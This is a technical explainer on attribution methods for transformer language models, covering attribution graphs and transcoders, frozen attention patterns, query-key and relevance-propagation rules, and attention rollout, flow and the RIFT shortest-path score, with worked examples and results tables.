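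Because $A$ has a row for each target, the influence scores are $wB$, where $w$ is a row of output probabilities. The published pseudocode instead computes $Bw$, with $w$ as a column. In the example, $Bw$ selects the last column of $B$, which is all zeros because nothing flows out of an output node. $Bw$ would be correct for an economist's table, where each buyer has a column. The paper's text correctly describes the calculation as a weighted average of the rows.

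The choice of which output to explain also matters. By default, the open-source library *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) covers the ten most likely next tokens, or fewer if fewer account for 95 percent of the probability. It can also explain the difference between two logits, such as those of "is" and "are". In *Shared Semantics, Divergent Mechanisms*, Cho, Roh and Kim (2026) sampled 500 answers to each of 300 ambiguous questions from the open model Qwen3-8B and found that even answers with similar meanings could have different feature attributions.

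### What absolute values discard

In the example, "key" and "cabinets" have the same influence, although "key" supports "is" and "cabinets" opposes it. Keeping the signs gives contributions of 3 for "key", −2 for "cabinets" and 1 for the error node, which add up to the logit of 2. DecompX's straight-line rule would give the same scores, because an active JumpReLU feature passes on its input unchanged.

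Absolute values also prevent paths from cancelling. A token that raises a logit by 3 along one path and lowers it by 3 along another has no net effect in the linear graph, but it can have a high influence score. So the scores can help find important nodes, but they don't measure how much of the logit each node contributes.

The advantage is stability, and Walker and Ewetz set negative scores to zero for the same reason. The pruned graph keeps the signs of its direct edges. For example, in a graph for the sport that Michael Jordan plays, basketball-related features have positive edges to "basketball" and negative edges to "football".

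The scores therefore also depend on how finely the units divide the computation. If one feature with an edge of 1 became two features with edges of 3 and −2, the combined weight before scaling would rise from 1 to 5, although the total effect would still be 1.

### How much of the model is left in the graph?

With the default settings, pruning typically leaves about a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500. Ameisen and colleagues measure what remains with a completeness score, the share of nodes' inputs that doesn't come from error nodes or pruned nodes, with more weight on influential nodes. For one prompt about an acronym, a threshold of 95 percent in step 5 left 236 nodes with a completeness of 0.87, the default of 80 percent left 55 nodes with 0.70, and 70 percent left 27 nodes with 0.58. Ameisen and colleagues call their choice of thresholds arbitrary.

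Error nodes can account for much of the influence even before pruning. For a prompt from a patent document, the replacement score was 0.61 with the cross-layer transcoder and 0.37 with per-layer transcoders, so 39 and 63 percent of the influence, respectively, came from error nodes. *Cross-Layer TopK* (November 2026) reports a replacement score of 0.617 and a completeness of 0.902 for its best design.

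Sometimes the errors hide nearly all of the model's computation. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for malware in a request written with scrambled letters, and the model refused. Almost all the nodes at the scrambled tokens were error nodes, so they couldn't trace which part of the request had led to the refusal.

### Tests against the original model

The local replacement model matches the original by construction, so only an intervention can show whether the two work alike. On 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues removed each active feature in turn from the 18-layer model. Influence scores predicted the change in the output better than direct edges or activation strength did. For pairs of features, graph influence had a Spearman rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect that removing the earlier feature had on the later one.

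The 0.72 figure is weaker evidence than it appears, because part of it probably results from the test's design. The interventions held attention patterns fixed, so the test couldn't detect effects through changed attention. According to the paper, the intervention method also makes direct links "nearly forced to be confirmed", because those links follow from fixed linear weights. Only effects through intermediate features provide a real test.

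A more general test compared the effects of making the same small changes to hidden states in the original model and in the local replacement model. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. Over further layers, their directions gradually became less similar and their sizes diverged badly, especially with larger transcoders. This is a problem for long paths, which depend on predictions many layers ahead.

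The case studies are more encouraging but less strict. For the sum 36 + 59, the graph of Claude 3.5 Haiku has separate paths for the last digit and the approximate size of the answer. When Ameisen and colleagues reversed the sign of the features for a number ending in 6, the answer changed from 95 to 98. Only the last digit changed, as expected if the paths are separate. The new last digit matches that of 9 + 9, but reversing the features for a number ending in 9 gave 91, whereas matching 6 + 6 would have given 92. The result therefore supports separate paths more than a precise account of either one. Across their case studies, the researchers typically changed several features at once and chose the range of layers with the largest effect.

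*Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) also reports mixed results from testing similar linear edges, using 36,000 interventions on 300 conversations. The strongest edges predicted the direction of the effect almost every time, but they predicted its size less accurately as conversations grew from two to six turns.

*Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (2026) reports that removing a single cross-layer feature usually has no effect. In the open model Gemma-2-2B, only about 185 features had any effect on average. The paper attributes this to redundancy. If that is right, the features resemble the inputs to max(*a*, *b*), where removing either one changes nothing.

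A feature's connections can reveal more than its label. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes two features that both seemed to represent "green" and were active when a model answered a question about the colour of grass. Inhibiting the first changed the answer to "Red", while inhibiting the second had no effect. The first was strongly linked to later features for naming colours, and the second to features for the numerical colour codes used in web pages.

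### Paths depend on the chosen units

An edge in an attribution graph can skip many layers, so a path's length is measured in edges rather than layers. The average path length weights each path from a token to the output by the product of its normalised edge weights. In the example with "key" and "cabinets", the two-edge paths have a total weight of 0.5 and the one-edge path has a weight of 0.25, so the average length is (2 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.25) / 0.75, or about 1.7.

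Ameisen and colleagues compared two graphs of the 18-layer model for the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", which the model completes with "Denmark". The average path length was 2.3 with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders. The per-layer graph contained a path of length 7 made up entirely of Copenhagen features, each activating the next. In the cross-layer graph, features in layer 1 replaced the whole chain.

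The model, the prompt and the output were the same, so path length depends partly on how the graph divides the computation. Ameisen and colleagues prefer the shorter paths because they are easier to understand and less likely to break when one feature is missing. But the per-layer graph showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other across layers. If the original model does this too, the cross-layer graph does not show part of the computation.

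Attribution graphs can also use ordinary neurons. Ameisen and colleagues found neurons much worse than transcoders on their measures, but Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, got good results after changing the attribution method. They studied how Llama-3.1-8B chooses between singular and plural verbs after phrases like "the key to the cabinets". When they set all but about 200 neurons to their average values, the model kept almost all of its preference for the right verb. Setting those 200 to their averages instead removed almost all of the preference.

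Arora and colleagues also studied a question that Anthropic had traced with a cross-layer transcoder, in which the model must go from a city to its state and then to the state's capital. They found small groups of neurons for the intermediate steps and could change the answer by changing those neurons.

Graphs built from neurons don't need error nodes, but they do need another rule for dividing credit. A neuron in Llama multiplies two numbers that both depend on the hidden state, and the method gives half the credit to each, as Shapley values do for *ab*. Researchers have to choose this rule, but the neurons are already in the model, whereas transcoder units have to be learned through training.

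Transcoder features and MLP neurons also overlap. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, examined 13 open-source transcoders and found that in late layers, roughly half or more of the feature activations typically came from features that closely matched single neurons. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, they compared how the transcoder and the MLP respond to small changes in their input. The cosine similarity between the two response matrices was only about 0.3. The features that matched neurons reached this level on their own, while the other features reached only about 0.05. A low similarity suggests that attributions through the transcoder may point to the wrong inputs even if its output is accurate.

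Most of the other features also changed when Shabalin and Piotrowski retrained the transcoder from a different random start, which makes it harder to treat paths through them as facts about the model. Transcoder features may still be useful, since they identified specific two-word phrases far better than neurons did.

Predicting effects well also doesn't show which units are right. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) uses whole components, such as an entire MLP, as its units. In models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, its linear scores correlated with the effect of cutting a component's connections to later components, with rank correlations of 0.72 to 0.96 within layers.

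### Right outputs for the wrong reasons

Two toy models show how a transcoder can be accurate and still give a wrong attribution. In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (August 2025), Olah trained transcoders on a network that computes the absolute value of each input separately, so each output depends on only one input. The transcoders normally recovered this solution. But when 5 percent of the training examples were the same point, with the first three inputs equal to 1 and the rest 0, the transcoder learned a feature that recognised this point and produced the first three outputs at once.

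At that point, the first output should be attributed entirely to the first input. A path through the new feature would instead attribute a third of it to each of the first three inputs, although two of them are irrelevant. The transcoder learns this feature because handling a common example with one active feature instead of three reduces the sparsity penalty. Olah found that training the transcoder to respond to small input changes as the original network does largely removed the problem in this toy model.

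Cross-layer transcoders can also skip steps in the computation they reproduce. In *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, Lange and colleagues (2026) built a two-layer network that outputs "true" if *a* differs from *b* and *c* differs from *d*. The first layer makes the two comparisons and the second combines them. A cross-layer transcoder reproduced both layers perfectly on all 16 possible inputs without using any second-layer features. Its first-layer features worked as a lookup table and wrote the final answer directly. Per-layer transcoders were also perfectly accurate but kept the two steps.

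The training penalty encourages this shortcut. It depends on the length of a feature's decoder vectors joined into one vector, so spreading a feature over *N* layers with equal strength multiplies that length by only √*N*. Using a separate feature in each layer would multiply the total penalty by about *N*.

It is harder to tell whether this happens in language models. Lange and colleagues traced how Gemma-2-2B predicts "sell" after "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or" in a standard software licence. In the per-layer graph, general features for lists of present-tense verbs combined with features for words about selling. In the cross-layer graph, the output depended mainly on features in the first two layers, which suggests that the model had memorised the text. Suppressing the verb features changed "sell" to "selling", and had a similar effect in a made-up licence that the model couldn't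 have memorised. This favours the per-layer graph, but Lange and colleagues acknowledge that the cross-layer graph could still be right, because nobody knows the true circuit.

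## What is missed when attention patterns are held fixed?

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". When Ameisen and colleagues built an attribution graph for this prompt, it had strong direct edges from the earlier "Sally" to the output. But the graph didn't show why the model had attended to "Sally" rather than some other word. The model probably did so because "Sally" came right after the first "Aunt" and the text had now reached another "Aunt". Researchers had already explained this mechanism in small attention-only models, and they call the attention heads that carry it out induction heads. Ameisen and colleagues concede that their newer method could count as a regression here.

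The same problem arose with a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended. The options were (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865, and the model chose B. The graph traced this answer to the letter B in the question, but not to anything that explained how the model had recognised 1945 as the right year.

Both gaps come from freezing the attention patterns. The attention weight determines where to read, and the value vector determines what to copy. As with the product *ab*, freezing the attention weight assigns all the credit to the value vector. This is a reasonable way to trace where the copied content came from, since it did come from "Sally", but it can be badly wrong about what would happen if another word changed.

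Suppose one head attends to "Sally" with a weight of 0.9, and full attention would add 10 to the logit of "Sally", so the head adds 9. If replacing the first "Aunt" with an unrelated word lowers the weight to 0.5, the head adds only 5. Its contribution falls by four ninths, although the frozen trace attributed none of it to the first "Aunt".

The model may not keep what it copies separate from where it sends it. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues compared features that learned both what to copy and where to send it with features that learned only what to copy. The jointly trained features were generally easier to interpret and did better on most quantitative comparisons, so the researchers think the two are likely coupled. They described explaining why models attend where they do as the core remaining problem.

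### Competition in the softmax

Attention weights sum to one, so raising one token's score lowers the weight of every other token. In the example "the key to the cabinets", the five scores were 0, 2, 0, 0 and 1, which gave "key" a weight of 56 percent and "cabinets" 21 percent. If the score of "cabinets" rises from 1 to 2, both get 42 percent, so the weight of "key" falls by a quarter even though its score is the same.

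If $s_k$ is the score of position $k$ and $a_j$ the weight of position $j$, the effect of a small change is

$$\frac{\partial a_j}{\partial s_k} = a_j\,(\delta_{jk} - a_k)$$

where $\delta_{jk}$ is 1 if $j = k$ and 0 otherwise. The formula implies that adding the same number to every score changes nothing. Something that adds 5 to the score of "Sally" is therefore irrelevant if it also adds 5 to all the others.

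The effect of changing a score also depends on how close the other scores are. Suppose the head in the example reads from only two positions. A weight of 0.9 on "Sally" then means its score is 2.2 higher than the other one, and the first "Aunt" accounts for all of that difference. Without that contribution, the weight would fall to 0.5. If the difference had been 4.6, the weight would have been 0.99, and losing the same 2.2 would have lowered it only to 0.92.

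### Attributing scores to pairs of features

*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) describes a growing line of work on why a model attends to a particular token. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended attribution graphs to include these reasons. They use sparse autoencoders, which approximate each hidden state as a sum of a few learned feature vectors. If the state at position $i$ is a sum of vectors $u_p$, and the state at position $j$ is a sum of vectors $w_r$, then the score before the softmax is

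$$s_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_h}} \sum_p \sum_r u_p\, W_{QK}\, w_r^{\top}$$

The sums include a bias and the part of each state that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct, so the terms add up exactly. Each term pairs a feature at the position that reads (the query side) with one at the position it reads from (the key side).

This expansion credits a joint effect to a pair of features, which avoids dividing it between them. The chosen features fully determine the expansion, but a different autoencoder would give different pairs. Scoring a single token still requires choosing how to split the credit for each pair. There are also many pairs, since 100 active features at each of two positions give 10,000 terms for a single head.

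Kamath and colleagues also calculate how much each head contributes to each edge of the graph. With transcoders, an edge can skip many layers, so the number of possible routes through heads grows exponentially. They therefore place features after every layer, which limits each edge to one attention step but makes edges through MLPs nonlinear.

For the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the method found two stages. Some heads first copy information from "Aunt" to the position of "Sally", because features for a first name match features for a title that comes before a name. Later heads at the second "Aunt" attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. Kamath and colleagues then removed the features for an aunt's or uncle's name at the position of "Sally", but only from the calculation of attention scores in 3 to 10 percent of the heads. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and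 predicted generic names for aunts instead.

This test revealed another effect that a frozen trace leaves out. When the researchers froze the patterns of all the other heads, they needed to change fewer than half as many heads to get the same result. They suspect that when one head stops attending to "Sally", a later head compensates.

In the multiple-choice example, the important heads attended to features that mark a correct answer, and did so more strongly when the context required choosing an option. Weakening these features at option B and adding them to another option changed the model's answer. Kamath and colleagues couldn't fully trace how the model computed that 1945 was correct, because error nodes hid the inputs that came from other tokens.

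Holding attention patterns fixed can hide why a model gives one answer rather than another. For example, a model answers yes when asked whether a banana is yellow and no when asked whether it is red. In both cases, the features behind the answer received strong inputs from the word "banana", and these inputs did not clearly explain the different answers. The difference came from two groups of attention heads, one that attends from the colour to "banana" when the two match and another that does so when they clash. Replacing "yellow" with "red" only in the queries of these heads was enough to change the answer from yes to no.

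*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) reports a similarly simple result for opposites. In a model trained further to make its attention sparse, five query-key pairs accounted for 80 percent of the attribution from features for "large" to the output "small". The same kind of analysis on the ordinary model gave a much more complicated circuit, so such a short explanation may not be possible without retraining.

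Query-key attributions explain a head's attention scores but not the attention weights computed from them. Kamath and colleagues can list the negative terms at every position, but they have no automatic way to find the ones that stopped a head from attending elsewhere. A large term may also have little effect on the attention pattern if it raises all the scores about equally.

### Following the actual attention weight

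ACC++, a method that Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, introduced, does account for competition. It starts with one head and one attention weight, such as the weight of "Sally" at the second "Aunt". A standard matrix factorisation, the singular value decomposition, splits the head's query-key matrix into pairs of directions:

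$$W_{QK} = \sum_k \sigma_k\, u_k^{\top} v_k$$

Here $u_k$ and $v_k$ are row vectors for the query and key sides, and $\sigma_k$ is the strength of the pair. Every earlier component's output along one of these directions is a candidate signal. ACC++ uses integrated gradients to estimate how much each candidate contributes to the weight after the softmax. It then removes the highest-scoring candidates one by one, recomputing the weight each time, until it falls below a threshold. A query-side candidate that adds the same amount to every position's score gets no credit, because it doesn't change the weights.

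ACC++ traces the query side and the key side separately, keeping the keys fixed when it removes signals from the query and vice versa. If a match needs both sides, each can therefore get full credit for it, just as each factor of *ab* has a removal score of 1. Within one side, using integrated gradients to rank the candidates is a choice, and so is the threshold.

Franco and colleagues tested ACC++ on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the bottle to". An earlier version, which used a linear substitute for the softmax, produced graphs averaging 688 nodes and 7,086 edges for Gemma-2 2B. ACC++ reduced these to 87 nodes and 215 edges. For GPT-2 Small, the number of edges fell from 639 to 154. Removing the signals in the smaller graphs still takes away the attention, which suggests that many components in the larger graphs were not needed to explain it.

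The signals can also differ between cases where the copying looks the same. In GPT-2 Small, one head helps to copy the correct name whether it comes first or second in the opening clause. When the name comes second, the head relies on a signal that an automatic labelling system described as "second item in a parallel pair". When it comes first, the head uses more general signals about parallel structure. These labels are only suggestive. In GPT-2 Small, 63 percent of them passed a statistical test of whether they fitted the signals better than chance, but only 31 percent did in Gemma-2 2B.

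ACC++ doesn't provide a full attribution to tokens because it can't trace what caused an MLP to produce a signal. For example, if an MLP converts "1945" and the question into a feature for a correct answer, the trace ends at that MLP.

### Conserving relevance through attention

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the output score, called relevance, and passes it back through the network one layer at a time until it reaches the input tokens. Its central requirement, conservation, is that each layer's relevance should add up to the same total.

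Multiplying gradients by inputs doesn't conserve relevance through attention. *XAI for Transformers* (2022) solved this by treating the attention weights as constants, a method later papers call CP-LRP. In *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), Arras, Puri and colleagues identify this as the "signal-take-all" rule, since it assigns all the relevance to the value and none to the attention weight. Conservation therefore doesn't show that relevance is divided correctly between the two.

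Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, instead give half of each product's relevance to the attention weight and half to the value. To pass the weights' relevance back through the softmax, they use

$$R_{s_j} = s_j \Big(R_{a_j} - a_j \sum_k R_{a_k}\Big)$$

where $R_{a_j}$ is the relevance of weight $j$ and $R_{s_j}$ is the relevance of its score. They then divide each score's relevance equally between the query and the key.

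In the example with two positions, the head adds 9 to the logit, so 4.5 goes to the value at "Sally" and 4.5 to the attention weight. If the scores are 2.2 and 0, the softmax rule passes back only 2.2 × (4.5 − 0.9 × 4.5), or about 0.99. The other 3.51 doesn't reach any token. Achtibat and colleagues assign it to a hidden bias, because a softmax gives equal positive weights even when all its inputs are zero. They count this relevance as conserved, while Arras and colleagues say the rule doesn't conserve the total between the softmax's inputs and outputs.

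The division between positions is also not uniquely determined. Adding 2 to both scores leaves the attention weights and the model's output unchanged, but the rule then assigns 1.89 instead of 0.99 to the score of "Sally", and −0.90 instead of 0 to the other score.

Splitting a product's relevance equally between two factors matches their Shapley values from a baseline of zero. When more than two factors are multiplied, the result depends on how the network groups them. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. Computing 2 × 3 first gives relevances of 6, 6 and 12, while computing 3 × 4 first gives 12, 6 and 6. Shapley values for the whole product would be 8 each. The paper also compares two small image classifiers built with the same weights and outputs, differing only in the order of multiplication. AttnLRP's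 scores for the two had a correlation of 0.79 instead of 1.

It isn't clear whether including the attention weights improves the scores. The table compares CP-LRP, which freezes the weights, with AttnLRP. The measures differ between rows, but higher is always better.

| Source and test | CP-LRP | AttnLRP |
|---|---|---|
| Achtibat and colleagues: replacing tokens in film reviews, LLaMa 2-7b | 1.72 | 2.50 |
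| Achtibat and colleagues: replacing tokens in Wikipedia text, LLaMa 2-7b | 7.85 | 10.93 |
| Achtibat and colleagues: top token lies in the marked answer, Mixtral 8x7b | 0.50 | 0.96 |
| You and colleagues: correlation with removing single tokens, SST, BERT-base | 0.52 | 0.22 |
| You and colleagues: correlation with removing single tokens, IMDB, BERT-base | 0.26 | 0.25 |

You et al. found that freezing the attention weights helped most in the middle and later layers. They suspect that the softmax rule is a poor guide to large changes because it uses only the slope at the current attention scores. *Playing the Network Backward* reports a similar result in image models, where a measure of how well the attribution scores located objects fell from 0.711 to 0.624 when a full gradient passed through the attention block. So the query-key computation matters, but a bad estimate of its effect can be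 worse than leaving it out.

Position is another complication, because an induction head depends on the order of tokens. In *Revisiting LRP*, Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) point out that earlier LRP methods for transformers ignore positional encoding, which also breaks conservation. Kamath and colleagues left the effect of position on the "Aunt Sally" pattern for future work.

### Dividing the credit three ways

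*Every Component Is a Lookup* presents another way to send credit through the attention pattern. It describes attention and MLPs as the same operation, in which scores select from a set of values. Its method, UNPACK, works backwards from a logit. At each head, it divides the credit among the positions the head read from, according to how much each contributed to the output. It then sends a third of each position's credit to whatever produced the key, a third to whatever produced the query and a third to whatever produced the value.

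The table applies the different rules to the "Aunt Sally" head. To keep the example simple, the first "Aunt" supplies only the key, the second "Aunt" only the query, and "Sally" only the value. Removing either the key or the query lowers the weight on "Sally" to 0.5.

| Rule | First "Aunt" | Second "Aunt" | "Sally" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen pattern | 0 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Removal | 4 | 4 | 9 | 17 |
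| Shapley values | 1.33 | 1.33 | 6.33 | 9 |
| AttnLRP | 0.49 | 0.49 | 4.50 | 5.49 |
| UNPACK | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 |

The equal thirds are a choice, since any three weights that sum to 1 would conserve the total. UNPACK gives the first "Aunt" as much credit as "Sally", although removing "Sally" would have more than twice the effect.

UNPACK also needs a safeguard when contributions nearly cancel, as in the earlier example where 1.1 and −1 became shares of 11 and −10. The safeguard limits these shares to about 0.65 and −0.60, but they then add up to only 0.06 instead of 1, so most of the credit is lost. In a test on 15 prompts, the scores ranked tokens well with the safeguard but no better than chance without it.

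The main test of the token scores used 300 sentences and GPT-2 Small. It set the tokens' embeddings to zero one after another, once starting with the highest-scoring tokens and once with the lowest-scoring ones. A larger area between the two resulting curves of the predicted word's probability means a better ranking.

| Method | Area |
|---|---|
| UNPACK | 0.085 |
| Information flow routes | 0.084 |
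| AttnLRP | 0.066 |
| CP-LRP | 0.049 |
| Random ranking | −0.001 |

AttnLRP does better than CP-LRP on the ranking test, and this supports including the query-key computation. But Ferrando and Voita's information flow routes, which like CP-LRP use the recorded attention weights without explaining them, do almost exactly as well as UNPACK, so the test gives little reason to prefer UNPACK's three-way split.

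The split is more useful for explaining the role of a particular token. In the sentence about Mary and John, the second "John" causes some heads to change the queries of the name-copying heads, so that the name-copying heads favour "Mary". Earlier patching experiments had identified the heads that make this change. Across 100 such prompts, UNPACK always found at least one of them among the sources of those queries, and the highest-ranked one typically came first among heads outside the initial layer. UNPACK found them among the sources of the keys less than half the time.

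*Every Component Is a Lookup* also measures how much this suppression lowers the credit the repeated name gets for predicting itself. Compared with prompts in which no name repeats, and after adjusting for position, the credit fell by 67 percent with CP-LRP, 89 percent with AttnLRP and 109 percent with UNPACK. CP-LRP presumably detects part of the effect because the attention weights it freezes already reflect the suppression. The paper notes that the correct figure is unknown, so a larger fall doesn't mean a method is better.

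### Normalisation

Normalisation creates similar competition within one hidden state. Suppose token $a$ contributes (3, 0), token $b$ contributes (0, 4), and normalisation divides their sum by its length, 5. The result is (0.6, 0.8). Without $b$, it would be (1, 0). So $b$ reduces the first number from 1 to 0.6, although its contribution to that number is zero.

These are the scores for the first number, 0.6, if the zero vector stays zero:

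| Rule | Token *a* | Token *b* |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen scale | 0.6 | 0 |
| Removal | 0.6 | −0.4 |
| Gradient times input | 0.384 | −0.384 |
| Shapley values | 0.8 | −0.2 |

Gradient times input sums to zero because scaling the whole vector doesn't change the normalised result. Real models add a tiny number to the denominator for stability, but Achtibat and colleagues note that more than 99 percent of the relevance would still be lost. *XAI for Transformers* therefore also freezes the scale. AttnLRP uses the same rule and derives it from a linear approximation around zero, a reference point that still has to be chosen.

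UNPACK and attribution graphs also hold the normalization scale fixed. A method that does this can explain the attention pattern and still miss a token that matters mainly because it makes the hidden state longer, which shrinks every other contribution.

### Features that stay inactive

Attribution graphs also miss tokens that matter because they keep a feature inactive, as with the "can't answer" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The graphs could include inactive features, but there are tens of millions of them and most are irrelevant to any given prompt. Ameisen and colleagues found the relevant ones by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented Michael Batkin, and looking at features active in at least one of the two. The explanation therefore again depends on the choice of contrasting text. The researchers also suggest looking for inactive features that would become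 active if a single other feature were removed, which wouldn't require a second prompt.

Looking at the model's general connections instead of those on one prompt doesn't fully solve the problem. Many of these connections are interference with no useful role, and a natural filter keeps only connections between features that are often active together. But if one feature reliably suppresses another, the two are rarely active together, so the filter would discard their connection.

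## What happens to rollout and flow as layers are added?

With enough layers, attention rollout gives every output position almost the same scores, because each extra layer averages them again. In a decoder, rollout and attention flow also come to rank tokens mainly by how early they appear, because the causal mask gives early tokens far more paths to the last position. This ranking is a fault only if early tokens don't really have more influence, and researchers who measure influence in different ways disagree about whether they do.

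### Rollout's rows grow alike

Each row of the rollout matrix contains the scores for one output position. Adding a layer replaces every row with a weighted average of the existing rows, which can bring them closer together but can't push the most different pair further apart. The Dobrushin coefficient measures how different the rows of a matrix $P$ still are:

$$\kappa(P) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\max_{i,k} \sum_j |P_{ij} - P_{kj}|$$

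The coefficient is 0 if all rows are equal and 1 if two of the rows share no token with nonzero weight. The coefficient of a product of matrices is at most the product of their coefficients. In the three-token decoder, it is 0.9 for layer 1, 0.95 for layer 2 and 0.785 for the two layers together.

In *Interior Interpretability with Attention Rollout*, Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026) measured the coefficient in encoders that predict a person's age from 72 metabolic and clinical measurements, with one token per measurement. They averaged the rollout matrices over everyone in the test set.

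| Layers | 3 | 5 | 7 | 11 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dobrushin coefficient | 0.17 | 0.047 | 0.012 | 0.00076 | 0.0000015 |

At 20 layers, the output position the user asks about makes practically no difference. The models explained between 68.6 and 69.8 percent of the variance in age, so their accuracy hardly changed with depth.

The coefficient roughly halves with each layer, close to what rollout would give if attention were completely uniform. With uniform attention and a residual weight of 0.5, the coefficient after $L$ layers is exactly $2^{-L}$, or about 0.000001 for 20 layers. With a weight of 0.81, the average share that Kobayashi and colleagues measured in BERT-base, it would be 0.015. So the rapid decay is probably due in large part to the assumed residual weight.

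Biccari and colleagues also derive an upper limit for a single input:

$$\kappa(R) \le \prod_{l=1}^{L} \frac{1 + \kappa(W^{l})}{2}$$

Here $W^{l}$ is the averaged attention pattern of layer $l$ before the residual correction. Every factor is below 1, but the factors could approach 1 in later layers, so the formula doesn't guarantee that the coefficient goes to zero. The measured values may also exaggerate the effect for a single person, because averaging over people can itself make rows more alike.

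The row that all the others approach can still contain some information. In the trained models, it was about eight times as far from uniform as in untrained ones. On average, half to three quarters of its top six measurements were also in the top six of a gradient-based approximation to Shapley values. But over all 72 measurements, the correlation between the two rankings was near zero.

In a decoder, we know in advance which row the others will approach. The first position can attend only to itself, so its row always gives the first token a score of 1. The other rows can become alike only by moving towards that one. Repeating the two layers of the three-token decoder gives these scores for the last position:

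| Layers | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.215 | 0.425 | 0.360 |
| 4 | 0.494 | 0.376 | 0.130 |
| 8 | 0.831 | 0.152 | 0.017 |
| 16 | 0.986 | 0.014 | 0.000 |

### Early tokens have more paths

A path from position $s$ to position $t$ has to cover $t-s$ positions in $L$ layers, and each layer can cover any number of them, including none. The number of ways to do this is

$$N(s,t) = \binom{t-s+L-1}{L-1}$$

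In a 28-layer decoder, the previous token has 28 paths to the last position, while a token 100 positions back has about 3 × 10²⁷. Abnar and Zuidema, who tested their methods only on encoders, warned that in a decoder, both rollout and flow would be biased towards the initial tokens.

*RIFT*, an October 2026 paper by Jin, Dong and Li, works out the size of this bias for a simplified network in which every link has the same weight $c$. It compares the two methods with a score that uses only the single best path:

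| Score | Value for a token at position $s$ | Growth with distance |
|---|---|---|
| Rollout | $c^{L} N(s,t)$ | like $(t-s)^{L-1}$ |
| Flow | $c\,(t-s+1)$ | linear |
| Best path | $c/L$ | none |

Rollout adds up the paths, each with weight $c^L$. For flow, the token at position $s$ has $t-s+1$ outgoing links to positions from which it can still reach $t$. Flow can fill all of these links at once because each has its own route: move to that position in the first layer, stay there, and move to $t$ in the last layer. The best path has the same score from every starting position because every path has $L$ links of equal weight.

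Jin and colleagues originally expected a different score, effective resistance, to work best. It treats the network as an electrical circuit, in which adding wires in parallel lowers the resistance. Lee (2025) conjectured in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* that earlier tokens have a lower effective resistance to the output. The proposition confirms this for equal weights, so effective resistance has the same bias as flow.

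Real attention weights aren't equal, since each row must sum to 1. But there is a simple reason why flow still favours early tokens. Everything that flows from token $s$ to the output must enter the final node from one of the positions $s$ to $t$, so the flow can't exceed the total weight of those links in the last layer:

$$\text{flow}(s) \le \sum_{j=s}^{t} A^{L}_{tj}$$

In the instruction-tuned version of Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, the flow equals this limit exactly. Each token's score is then the sum of its own last-layer weight and those of all later tokens. An earlier token therefore can never score lower than a later one, and the first token scores 1 whatever the text.

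### Following only the best path

Jin and colleagues' method, RIFT, uses the same graph as rollout, including the residual weight of 0.5. It gives each link a resistance of 1 divided by its weight and adds up the resistances along each path. A token's score is 1 divided by the lowest resistance of any path from it to the output. A link with weight 0.01 adds 100 to the total, so one very weak link is enough to give a path a high resistance.

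A shortest-path algorithm finds the best path for all tokens at once, working down from the last layer. Let $B_l(j)$ be the lowest resistance between position $j$ after layer $l$ and the output. At the top, $B_L$ is 0 for position $t$ and infinite for the others. Then

$$B_{l-1}(j) = \min_{i \ge j}\left[\frac{1}{A^{l}_{ij}} + B_l(i)\right], \qquad \text{RIFT}(s) = \frac{1}{B_0(s)}$$

For the three-token decoder, this gives:

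| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resistance from layer 1 to the output | 20.00 | 2.86 | 1.67 |
| Resistance from the embedding to the output | 6.19 | 4.29 | 3.33 |
| RIFT score | 0.16 | 0.23 | 0.30 |

Rollout ranks token 2 above token 3 because it adds up token 2's two paths. RIFT ranks token 3 above token 2 because token 3's only path is better than either of token 2's.

### How RIFT did on 576 prompts

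Jin and colleagues tested the scores on three Qwen3 models and one Llama 3.2 model, with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters. Most of the prompts were lists of made-up records such as "river: M", mixed with ordinary prose and followed by a question. Some questions required one record, some required two, and others required the first of two conflicting values. The remaining 128 prompts were questions with one-word answers about Wikipedia paragraphs.

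In each prompt, the researchers chose 12 words and replaced each one with a similar word, such as one letter with another. They recorded how much this changed the model's preference for the original answer, did the same with a second replacement, and averaged the sizes of the two changes. Before computing any of these effects, they defined success as RIFT beating token distance, rollout and flow in all nine datasets. RIFT won all 27 comparisons.

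The table gives average rank correlations with the replacement effects. The third column gives the correlation between the effects of the two replacements of the same word, which shows how noisy the effects are.

| Task | Prompts | Two replacements | RIFT | Distance | Rollout | Flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One record | 283 | 0.62 | 0.55 | −0.11 | 0.23 | 0.08 |
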